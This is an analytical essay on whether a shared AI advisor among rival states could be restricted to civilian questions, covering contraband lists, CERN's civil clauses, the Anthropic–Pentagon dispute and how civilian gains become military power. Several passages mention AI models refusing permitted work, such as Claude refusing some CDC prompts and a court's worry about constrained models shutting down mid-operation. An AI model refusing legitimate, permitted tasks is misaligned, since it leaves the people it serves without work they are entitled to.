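If any member of a shared advisor could hold any question, the backlog might be worse than Iraq's, because members could hold one another's questions in retaliation, which Iraq could not do to American contracts. Fear of retaliation might restrain them, or they might all retaliate until nobody got an answer. Approving questions by default, except those on a list of restricted subjects, would avoid this. But if adding a subject to the list required everyone's consent, a member that was ahead in a new military technology could keep that technology off it, as Russia has been able to block additions to Wassenaar's lists.

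The three lists of 1909 would be a reasonable starting point for the test questions. The members could put warhead design (Q1) on the absolute list and ordinary vaccination planning (Q6) on the free list. Batteries (Q2) and factoring (Q5) would be conditional, so the verdict would depend on who would use the answer. Every government wants advice on growth (Q3), so it would probably start on the free list, as cotton did. In a war, or a crisis close to war, Britain's argument of 1916 would apply to Q3 as well, and the dispute over Iraq's vaccines suggests that even Q6 could be taken off the free list.

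A board could also copy the rule that let suppliers deliver the harmless part of a contract. For example, it could release a vaccination schedule but withhold a paragraph on how the virus might escape the vaccine. Sometimes, though, the released part is useless without the withheld part. Gordon writes that Iraq was allowed to buy a sewage-treatment plant but not the generator to run it.

Advice differs more from goods after delivery, because a board could not track how an answer was used. UN observers could follow a canister of chlorine, so the committee could approve something dangerous and still limit what Iraq did with it. The Declaration of London also left military information off its lists of goods. A separate chapter allowed a navy to condemn a neutral ship for making a voyage specially to carry intelligence "in the interest of the enemy". The captors had to establish whom the information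 served, because there was no list of forbidden facts.

Approval by default is riskier for an AI's answers than it was for trucks. If the UN's experts wrongly approved 50 trucks, the council could add that truck model to the list before the next order, but adding a subject to the list would not take back an answer the AI had already given.

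## Excluding military users and sponsors

The UN's committee on Iraq spent years judging goods contract by contract, and a board would find answers harder to judge than goods such as trucks. Under an asker rule, the board avoids this work by checking who asks, who will use the answer or who pays. A laboratory that refuses all money from defence ministries doesn't have to decide whether a particular laser is a weapon. Research institutions have used such rules since the 1940s, and AI companies have tried them more recently.

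### Laboratories that refuse military work

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to bring together scientists whose countries had recently been at war. Its 1954 convention commits it to "have no concern with work for military requirements". The French version is closer to "refrains from any activity for military purposes". The English version therefore excludes work based on whose needs it meets, and the French based on its purpose.

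In practice, CERN pays most attention to the partner. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi et al., 2025) gives examples from John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London. Ellis once visited a possible partner with a CERN director-general, and the meeting ended early after the hosts revealed that they worked on military laser systems. CERN also turned down an institute that worked on ballistic missiles. It collaborates with some institutes that do military research, but only if a fence across the campus separates the military groups from the civilian ones. In each case, CERN could decide without knowing whether the proposed joint project had a military use.

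More than 70 German universities and institutes now have "civil clauses", which commit them to research for civilian and peaceful purposes. The Allied occupiers imposed the first one in 1946 on the Technical University of Berlin, which had helped to develop the V2 rocket. A nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe followed ten years later. Most institutions adopted their clauses voluntarily after long debates among staff and students.

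The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that it would never take part in research for war, and made a similar statement in 1967. In 2015 Japan's defence ministry began to fund university research directly for the first time. The council responded in 2017 by reaffirming both statements and criticising the new fund for letting the government intervene in research. It also said that because scientists cannot control how others use their results, they should look carefully at where the money comes from before they start.

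Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, must by law have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The European Commission has interpreted this as a rule about a project's aim, so researchers may develop technology that armies could also use, as long as the project pursues only civilian applications.

| | What makes research military | What the rule lets through |
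|---|---|---|
| CERN | Its aim, or a partner's other work | Published results that armies can read |
| German civil clauses | Usually its aim | Civilian research that turns out to have military uses |
| Science Council of Japan | Its aim and, since 2017, often its sponsor | The same research, paid for by a civilian body |
| Horizon Europe | The aim of the project | Dual-use technology developed for civilian reasons |

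None of these rules allows or forbids research on the basis of its results. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, comes closest by declaring that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes", but a laboratory can't enforce such a condition on readers of its papers. CERN has to publish its results or make them generally available, so armies can use them too. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web there in 1989 to help scientists share information. The project met every rule about partners, sponsors and aims, but armed forces all over the world now rely on the Web.

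### The dispute over civil clauses

European governments have been loosening these rules since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In January 2024 the European Commission published a white paper on supporting research with both civilian and military aims. In its defence plan of March 2025, the Commission said that the European Innovation Council, which funds new companies under Horizon Europe, would invest in dual-use technology. Germany's coalition government promised that year to remove obstacles to dual-use research and to cooperation between civilian and military researchers.

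Bavaria passed a law in 2024 that pushes its universities to work with the armed forces and prohibits civil clauses, which limit research to civilian purposes. In June 2024, the directors of DESY, a large physics laboratory in Hamburg, asked whether it should still restrict itself to civilian research, and opponents of a change soon started a petition. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, rules from the 1990s in effect barred public money for military research at civilian institutions. A minister allowed such funding in 2018 unless it supported offensive weapons, and the government has since relaxed the rules again. Under the 2018 rules, Flemish officials had to decide which weapons were "offensive", a term the superpowers could not agree on when they discussed spy satellites.

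Altmann and colleagues defend the clauses. Their best argument is that rivals can work together in a place where neither expects the other to be building weapons. CERN has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, from Israel and Palestine, and from Iran and the United States. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, adds that military work would bring secrecy, could make a laboratory in central Hamburg a target, and would discourage foreign partners from investing. Russia paid about 27% of the construction costs of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser that DESY operates. FONAS, a German-language association of disarmament researchers, worries that without a clause each scientist would have to decide alone whether military work is ethical, while grants and career incentives increasingly favour it.

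After Russia invaded Ukraine, however, CERN's council decided not to renew its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes when they expired in 2024. It did so because of what their governments had done, and didn't need to find that any of the physicists worked on weapons. The Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium now also considers the partner's country when it reviews projects with possible dual uses, and its list of problem countries includes Iran, Israel and Russia. A rule based on who is asking can easily become a rule about nationality, which would be no use to a shared advisor whose members include rivals.

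A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences also considers civil clauses too narrow for dual-use problems, because they restrict only military research, and notes that some may conflict with the freedom of research in Germany's constitution. Jürgen Scheffran, who defends the clauses, concedes that they cannot stop civilian research from having military relevance. In Spain, according to journalists' investigations, money from Horizon Europe and the European Defence Fund sometimes ended up benefiting companies whose technology was reportedly used in conflict zones such as Gaza.

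Both sides can be right because they expect different things of a clause excluding military users and sponsors. The clause can keep a scientist from working for an army, which may be all she wants, but a rival government would care about the army using her discoveries, which the clause cannot prevent.

### AI companies and military customers

OpenAI's terms of use once banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. In January 2024 the company removed those words, so the terms no longer excluded military users as a group, but it kept a ban on using the models to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said the old wording had left it unclear whether the terms allowed beneficial national security work, such as helping a Pentagon research agency secure software.

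Google never excluded military customers altogether. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on analysing drone footage, it promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would still work with armed forces in other areas. It dropped the promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In September 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described an intimate relationship between the American military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept had sued to obtain.

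Anthropic had been supplying its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

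### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. He also considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences.

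Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and told him that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He set a deadline of 27 February. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk to national security and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

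An advantage of the Pentagon's wording is that lawyers and courts already interpret the law. But it permits anything the law has not yet forbidden, and the government that uses the AI can change the law. This problem would be much worse with a shared advisor, because each member makes its own laws, so "lawful" would allow a general staff to ask whatever its own parliament permitted. The members could refer to international law instead, but that would bring back the non-aggressive reading of "peaceful purposes", which does not even block Q1.

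Anthropic's exceptions were narrower than a ban on military use, but they also needed definitions. Accounts of the dispute use different terms. The court's order refers to "lethal autonomous warfare", Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, refers to fully autonomous weapons, and Open Magazine's *The Claude War* describes weapons that select and attack people "without meaningful human control". Suppose a drone chooses a target and fires unless a soldier objects within three seconds. The drone is not fully autonomous, because the soldier can stop it, but few people would say she has meaningful control.

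Governments have struggled for years to define lethal autonomous weapons. The United States has described them to the United Nations as systems that can find, choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Critics say this could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). Another influential definition covers only systems that expand their abilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention, which leaves out most weapons in use. Some drones can switch between waiting for a person's approval and acting alone, so the same weapon could change category during a flight.

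Even so, the two sides may have come close to agreeing on wording. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, exchanged draft clauses for three months. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here".

They also disagreed about who would decide how the wording applied. According to Michael, Anthropic said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. He took this as a demand for a role in approving military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies. But Michael's objection would be stronger against a shared advisor, because its board would approve or refuse each question, and some members would represent the asking state's enemies.

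### Two courts, two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts.

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, had denied it a fair process and had misused a law meant for saboteurs. She struck down Trump's ban across the federal government, Hegseth's order to military contractors and one designation. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

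On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic brought this case under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

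The September ruling did not overturn the August one. The Pentagon had told the appeals court that the designations differed in legal authority, scope and procedure (MLex (2026)). The Pentagon may therefore exclude Claude from its own supply chain, while Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order to contractors remain blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

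The judges disagreed about retaliation, but their views of the technical risk are easier to reconcile. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot change a model or shut it down after delivery. The appeals court was also concerned that the restrictions built into Claude could make it unreliable. A model can refuse a task because of its training, even if nobody at the company intervenes after delivery. The members of a shared advisor would want it to refuse forbidden questions this way, but an army that depended on it would see the same refusals as failures.

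Both cases were about the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither court had to decide what counts as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that these terms cannot be defined. It is better evidence that defining them is not enough for an agreement, because the two parties were in the same country, already worked together and disagreed about only two uses.

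The government's ban on Anthropic also had a gap. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Justice Department conceded that the designation, which Lin later struck down, would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military system. So the Pentagon could have excluded Anthropic as a supplier and still received code that Claude had written.

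### What "exclusively" does in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers any type of organization, so a private company's targeting system is exempt if it has no other purpose. If someone later uses a military system for civilian work, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. The Act also covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, although an army's military use of it remains exempt.

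Because of the word "exclusively", a system with any civilian purpose counts as civilian. This is a sensible default for a safety law, because sellers of mixed systems then have to meet more requirements. In a civilian-only rule, the same default would loosen the restriction, because the members would have to answer any question classed as civilian. Of the six test questions, only Q1, on warheads, is exclusively military, so they would have to answer the other five.

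### When the asker is a state

CERN can refuse an institute that builds missiles because many other institutes don't build them. If the members of a shared advisor refused every state with armed forces, only Costa Rica, Iceland and a few others would be left. The members would instead have to restrict access within each state, letting civilian ministries ask questions and refusing the armed forces.

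| | Refused if it comes from | Allowed if it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Q1: a better warhead | An army | An energy department that designs warheads |
| Q2: a better battery | A navy | A transport ministry |
| Q3: faster national growth | A defence ministry | A finance ministry |
| Q4: another member's lowest offer | A defence ministry | A trade ministry |
| Q5: faster factoring | A military codebreaking agency | A university |
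| Q6: rapid vaccination | An army medical service | A health ministry |

The American laboratories that design nuclear warheads belong to the Department of Energy, a civilian department. In France, a separate directorate of the atomic energy commission does the same work, and the commission also does civilian research. The drafters could add such bodies to a list of military users, but they would then have to decide whether to include coast guards, armed police, civilian spy agencies and state-owned companies that make both airliners and fighters. Rivals could probably agree on most of the list, although each would want its own borderline agencies left off.

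A longer list would not stop ministries from passing answers on. A fence works at a laboratory because it separates people with different managers and projects. A government's finance and defence ministers sit in the same cabinet, and the transport ministry can email a battery design to the navy. The members could require promises of non-military use, like those in CERN's cooperation agreements, but Ellis admits that checking whether individual scientists keep them is difficult. Checking a ministry would be even harder if its own government had ordered it to share.

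A rule excluding military sponsors would work no better. Japanese scientists can recognise military money because it comes from a particular ministry's fund. But the members would pay for a shared advisor jointly out of their national budgets, and the same taxes pay for hospitals and warships. If a board asked which budget would pay for putting an answer to use, a government could fund the battery research through its transport ministry and let the navy buy the finished cells.

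The rule also blocks some questions that nobody would mind answering. If an army medical service wanted to vaccinate its soldiers against influenza (Q6), the board would turn it away, and the service would ask the health ministry to submit the question instead. A rule based on content can block a trustworthy asker. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to let the agency use the model in a way that suited its expertise. Because they knew who was asking, they could allow questions that would be suspicious from a stranger. A board could likewise use the asker's identity to relax a rule on content.

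Excluding armed forces would still slow them down. A staff officer who can question the advisor directly, correct it and ask again gets far more from it than one who must go through another ministry. In a battle, where the officer needs an answer within minutes, the delay might make the advisor useless to him. The exclusion would therefore substantially restrict using the advisor to run military operations, and the board could impose it without reading any questions. It would hardly hinder the development of a new battery or code-breaking method, because engineers can wait a few weeks for an answer and use it for years.

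An asker rule therefore does well on three of the four tests. Its verdicts are clear for most agencies, rivals could agree on them, and the board could check at once which ministry had sent a question. But the rule fits its aim badly, because Q2 to Q5 would all pass if a permitted ministry asked them.

The members might try to fix this by copying CERN's other rule and publishing every answer. No government could then gain a lead by secretly passing a battery design to its navy, because every other navy would have the same design. But publication would also give the design to governments that had never joined. Publication works at CERN because particle physicists rarely discover anything that their governments would want to hide from one another. Members could not publish the answer to Q4, because revealing the lowest offer a member would accept would harm it in negotiations with everyone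 else.

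## How economic, scientific and diplomatic gains become military power

If a board let a transport ministry ask about batteries, or a finance ministry about growth, it would probably strengthen that country's armed forces without anyone mentioning them. The main argument against a civilian-only rule is that no drafting could prevent this, because the trouble lies in the rule's aim and not in its wording. The argument has three premises:

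1. Superhuman advice on civilian questions would bring large gains.
2. States can turn such gains into military power.
3. The rule exists to stop the advisor from shifting the military balance among its members.

If all three are true, a rule that admits civilian questions fails even if "civilian" has a clear meaning that rivals agree on and can check, because the answers still shift the balance of power. To achieve its aim, the rule would have to exclude every question with a valuable answer, which is nearly everything the members would want to ask.

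But the argument depends on how large the gains are, how much of them reaches the armed forces and how unevenly the members share them. For example, few rivals would care if only a thousandth of the gain reached the army after twenty years.

### How large the gains might be

Most of the evidence that the advice would be valuable comes from forecasts. RAND, an American research institute, used a growth model to compare a world of narrow AI tools with one of AI agents that might amount to artificial general intelligence. In its simulations for 2025 to 2045, embracing agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, but at 5.8% it doubles in about 12. RAND presents these scenarios as possibilities, not predictions.

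Countries may gain very different amounts from AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and says that some countries already clearly lead in AI investment, performance and adoption. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) says the United States is getting a bigger boost from AI than some other economies, and cites its much higher investment in information and communications technology as a reason.

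An answer's usefulness also depends on whether a government can act on it. Finance ministries already receive good advice on growth (Q3) that their parliaments reject, and a superhuman advisor might not change that. Producing a better battery (Q2) depends more on factories than on parliamentary approval, so a country with a large battery industry could use the answer at once.

### From a larger economy to a larger army

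Suppose a country with an economy of $1 trillion spends 2% of it, or $20 billion a year, on defence, and that the shared advisor's advice makes the economy 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. If the share stays at 2%, the defence budget rises to $22 billion, which leaves another $2 billion a year for arms. The other $98 billion of extra output goes to households, companies and the rest of the government, though in a war the government could divert much of it to the military.

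The share may also rise as income grows. Collier and Hoeffler (2002), in *Military Expenditure*, studied 161 countries from 1960 to 1999 and found that richer countries spent a larger share of their income on the armed forces, perhaps because their governments could tax and borrow more. They estimate that a 10% rise in income per person goes with an extra 0.09 percentage points of GDP for defence. In the example, that would lift the share to 2.09% and the extra spending to almost $3 billion. The estimate is an average across very different countries, so it is a rough guide to what any one of them would do.

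The political scientist Joanne Gowa made the same point about trade in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994). Trade makes both partners more efficient and frees resources they can use for their armies, so a country that trades with an enemy helps to arm it. Gowa and Edward Mansfield had tested the idea in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), using data on the major powers' trade over 80 years from 1905. They found that allies traded more with one another, especially when two blocs dominated world politics. This suggests that governments take the military effects of trade seriously, but it doesn't measure those effects.

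Political scientists call the ease of such conversions fungibility. Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), argued that political resources are much less fungible than money. The owner of an oil field can easily exchange it for a factory, but a state can't exchange its ability to deter a nuclear attack for leadership of the Third World. Baldwin compared a strong state that fails to get its way to a card player with a great bridge hand who "happened to be playing poker". Robert Art's reply to this line of thinking, *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996), argued that armed force is useful for more purposes than its critics allow, because its effects spill over into other areas and governments can link one issue to another.

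Baldwin and Art disagreed mainly about what a state can achieve with force. The argument against a civilian-only rule depends instead on whether a state can turn wealth and knowledge into force. Baldwin's ranking of resources supports that argument, because he expected money and information to be among the most fungible, and the advisor would supply information that makes money. But he also warned that a resource's usefulness depends on context, and an extra $2 billion for tanks would not help a country much against a rival across an ocean.

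Wealth seems to make armies fight better, as well as paying for them. Michael Beckley's *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010) compared each side's losses in battle and found that richer states consistently did better than poorer ones, even after allowing for the size of their forces. Democracy and Western culture made little difference once he took development into account. But richer countries also differ from poorer ones in education and organisation, which take decades to build, so a state that grew quickly by following the advisor might have to wait for much of this benefit.

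Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe expect a similar delay with AI. In *Engines of Power*, they study electricity as an example of a general-purpose technology, one that improves a wide range of activities. Electricity changed armed forces gradually, through uses such as communications, lighting and factories, and countries with a strong civilian electrical industry were better placed to benefit. Ding and Dafoe think AI will follow the same pattern. If so, answers to civilian questions that help build a country's industry could strengthen its army more in the long run than a few answers about weapons.

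Some knowledge becomes military power much faster. A country's codebreakers could start using a quicker way to factor large numbers (Q5) within weeks, without new factories or a larger budget, and could keep using it until rivals replaced their old encryption.

### Does civilian aid pay for weapons?

Development aid can free up money for a recipient's military, even when the recipient keeps its promise not to spend the aid on arms. If a donor builds a clinic that the government had planned to build itself, the government can spend the savings on rifles. *Military Spending and Official Development Assistance in Recipient States* (Tian and Lopes da Silva, 2020) cites an estimate that governments cut their own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14 for each dollar of health aid, though it is almost impossible to tell where the savings went.

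Collier and Hoeffler reached opposite conclusions about whether aid increases military spending in two versions of their research. In 2002 they found no detectable effect and concluded that donors "appear to be fully successful" in preventing aid from leaking into military budgets. In *Unintended Consequences* (2007), they concluded that aid was an important cause of military spending and fuelled regional arms races.

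In the 2007 version, Collier and Hoeffler tried to separate cause from effect, because a simple comparison can mislead if, for instance, donors cut aid to countries that arm themselves. They looked at the part of aid predicted by a recipient's political, cultural and geographic closeness to the five largest donors. They found that when aid rose by one percentage point of GDP, military spending rose by about 3.3%. The average country in their 2002 paper spent 3.4% of its GDP on the military, so this would be about 11 cents for each dollar of aid. Civitas' *How foreign aid exacerbates instability around the world* (2014) quotes a similar figure from Collier, along with his estimate that aid inadvertently pays for 40% of African military spending.

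Langlotz and Potrafke (2019), in *Does Development Aid Increase Military Expenditure?*, doubt this method because a country close to a major donor may expect the donor to protect it, and so keep a smaller army. The criticism is fair, but this flaw alone would make the estimated effect of aid too low. Langlotz and Potrafke used another method, based partly on how divided the donors' governments were, for 124 recipients from 1975 to 2012. After allowing for outliers, they found no effect in the full sample, but aid did raise military spending in countries that depended on it and were prone to conflict.

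War may explain much of the link between aid and military spending, because it makes countries need both aid and soldiers. Tian and Lopes da Silva studied 93 aid recipients from 2008 to 2017 and found no relationship in middle-income countries. In low-income countries, when aid as a share of government spending rose by one percentage point, the military's share of that spending rose by 0.09 points, or by 0.22 points in years of armed conflict. They warn that the correlation is fairly weak and that other factors may explain it.

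So the share of aid that ends up with the army is probably small in most countries and larger in those likely to fight. Even 11 cents in the dollar is a small share, but it is over five times the 2 cents in the budget example, probably because aid helps governments directly, while most of the gain from growth goes to households and companies. An answer that showed a health ministry how to run the same hospitals for less could therefore free more money for the army, for each dollar of gain, than an answer to Q3. A board looking for military questions would be unlikely to suspect a question about hospital management.

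### Civilian nuclear help and the bomb

A shared advisor would supply knowledge more than money, so civilian nuclear cooperation is a closer comparison. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied agreements under which countries help one another with peaceful nuclear technology. He concluded that even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, makes a state more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them.

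Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found a similar pattern in the technical help that the IAEA gives its members. States that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. The IAEA's help is probably the closest precedent for a shared advisor, since the states that receive it have promised not to use it for any military purpose.

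Critics question whether the help causes the weapons programmes. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. In his own research, Kroenig attributes proliferation to a narrower category of "sensitive" help, covering enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs. Causation could also run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has reason to sign agreements and ask for training.

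Hymans (2011) argues that civil cooperation may often hold back weapons programmes in developing countries. His case study is Yugoslavia under Tito, where contacts with foreign laboratories gave nuclear scientists opportunities to leave. A shared advisor would not have this effect, since a ministry could consult it without sending anyone abroad.

The strongest evidence that civilian gains do not automatically become military power comes from nuclear energy. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, lists 28 states that built, began building or inherited power reactors and never pursued the bomb. He also found that, between 1954 and 2000, states with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in any one year, compared with 0.25% for states without one. When he included reactors under construction, the chance was 0.51% with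 a reactor and 0.20% without. But the 0.51% represents only four cases in 780 yearly observations, and one of them was Iran, which had suspended work on its reactor when its weapons programme began.

Rich industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and also more able to build bombs, so Miller adjusted for income and industry. After that adjustment, states with a reactor working or under construction had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity, measured by steel and electricity, multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller acknowledges that, with so few cases, his tests might miss a real effect of reactors. But if the figures are roughly right, general industrial strength mattered more than the civilian technology that worried governments most.

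This supports the argument against a civilian-only rule, because a board would naturally examine a question about reactors more closely than one about making cheaper steel, even though the steel might contribute more to building a weapon.

Miller thinks political restraints offset the useful skills that states gain from nuclear power programmes, because a programme attracts scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and usually depends on imported fuel that suppliers can cut off. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, since Fuhrmann looked at a wide range of help and Miller at reactors that outsiders can watch. Members could similarly threaten to cut a state off from the advisor, but its factories could keep using old answers for decades, whereas a reactor stops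 without new fuel.

### When equal access preserves the balance

A better reply than "conversion is slow" is that the advisor would help everyone. If two rivals each gain $2 billion a year for arms, neither has moved ahead. The reply depends on what states care about. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) gives a simple formula for a state that worries about relative gains:

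U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds a gap between them. If both gain 2, then U is 2 for any k, and both should be happy to cooperate. If the state gains 2 and its partner gains 3, U falls to 1 when k is 1, and to −1 when k is 3, in which case the state would rather have no advisor.

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) models states that worry about a gap only because a partner might use its lead to attack. Cooperation can break down if war would do an attacker little enough harm to be a real option, but states can accept unequal gains if war would be too destructive. Duncan Snidal argued in the same year that the worry also fades as the number of states grows, because a state that loses ground to one partner may gain on several others. His argument would apply less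 if the members formed two hostile blocs, since each bloc would then watch the other as closely as a state watches a single rival.

Equal access to the advisor does not guarantee equal gains. In this example, A and B both ask Q3 and receive equally good answers. A has a $1 trillion economy, spends 2% of it on arms and grows by an extra 10%.

| How B differs from A | A's extra arms spending | B's extra arms spending |
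|---|---|---|
| No difference | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| B's weaker industry grows by only an extra 2% | $2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| B's economy is half the size | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| B spends 10% of its extra output on arms | $2 billion | $10 billion |

Equal access to the advisor fully preserves the military balance only when the countries are alike. If B has a smaller economy, it still spends half as much as A on arms, but the gap grows from $10 billion to $11 billion. If B puts more of its gain into arms than A does, its government creates the imbalance, even though the advisor helps both equally. If the members tried to correct this by giving B worse advice on growth, they would almost certainly punish its people for their government's budget.

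Delay can have the same effect as weaker industry, and a fixed delay leaves a larger gap when growth is faster. If B puts every answer to use five years after A and both economies grow by 3% a year, A's is 16% larger than B's. If both grow by 10% a year, it is 61% larger. In the central scenario of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, slower adoption of AI eventually leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise be.

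Equal gains can also leave both sides worse off. Collier and Hoeffler (2002) found that countries respond to their neighbours' military spending, so a common increase grows to about 2.5 times its original size. By their estimates, if two neighbours like A both grew by 10%, each might end up spending about $4.4 billion more on arms instead of $3 billion. Neither would gain a military advantage over the other, and both would have less money for everything else.

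### Could one country outgrow the rest?

AI might let a country become dominant through economic growth alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leading country in AI could come to produce over 99% of the world's output. That country would then have a decisive strategic advantage, even if it had threatened nobody and broken no international norm. A rule that banned only aggressive questions would still let the advisor help with every step of this growth.

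Forethought's argument starts with the claim that an economy grows faster as it gets larger, because AI lets a country invest its output in more labour, such as robots, which produce still more output. In its simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. Suppose A is worth $2 trillion and grows by 10% a year at first, while B is worth $1 trillion and grows by 5%. After five years A is worth $4 trillion and B about $1.3 trillion, so A is three times B's size, up from twice at the start. After nine years A is 11 times B's size. Both countries have the same technology throughout, so equal access to it would not stop B from falling further behind.

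The model leaves out trade and copying, as Forethought acknowledges. Countries that trade grow together, so a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow a bloc of all the others. It would need more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

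The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that the leader has to invent new technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart or steal it. Forethought tentatively concludes that the United States or China could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong page replied that spying and leaks happen at a human pace, which might be too slow if AI made progress much faster. The commenter thought even a small country with a years-long head start could win, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

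A shared advisor would make such a runaway lead less likely by giving followers the leader's best ideas directly. This is a good reason to let members ask Q3 and Q2 freely. A strict civilian-only rule that barred these questions could widen the gap if the leading member had its own AI outside the project and the others did not.

### Advice on bargaining

Equal access helps much less with Q4, which asks for the lowest offer another member would accept. Knowing that offer mostly lets one country gain money at the other's expense, whereas advice on growth can make both richer.

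Suppose one member would accept as little as $60 billion for a year's supply of gas, and another would pay up to $100 billion. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle on $80 billion. A buyer who learns the seller's limit can hold out for $61 billion, gaining $19 billion at the seller's expense. In Grieco's formula, this leaves the seller worse off whatever the value of k, its sensitivity to gaps in gains, so it would object even if it had no fear of war.

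The gain can also become power without being spent on defence. Baldwin uses "power" for getting another actor to do something it otherwise would not do, as the buyer has just done. A government could use the same kind of answer to obtain a naval base or permission to fly over a neighbour's territory. It might also learn that a small country would give up a distant island it has sworn to defend. The small country's threat to fight had kept the island safe, and the answer would remove that protection even if neither side's fleet changed.

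Giving both sides the answer would limit the damage in some cases. If the buyer and seller each knew the other's limit, they would be less likely to miss a deal that suited them both, although they would still have to agree how to split the $40 billion that separates their limits. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that states sometimes fight because each hides or exaggerates what it would fight for. An advisor that revealed both sides' limits might prevent such a war. But revealing them would still favour the side with the stronger position, and a state that relies on bluffing would lose the most.

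### What the rule might be for instead

The evidence supports the first two premises well enough to cause problems for a civilian-only rule. Most of the gain from civilian advice would never reach an army, but the advice might be so valuable that even a small share of the gain would matter militarily.

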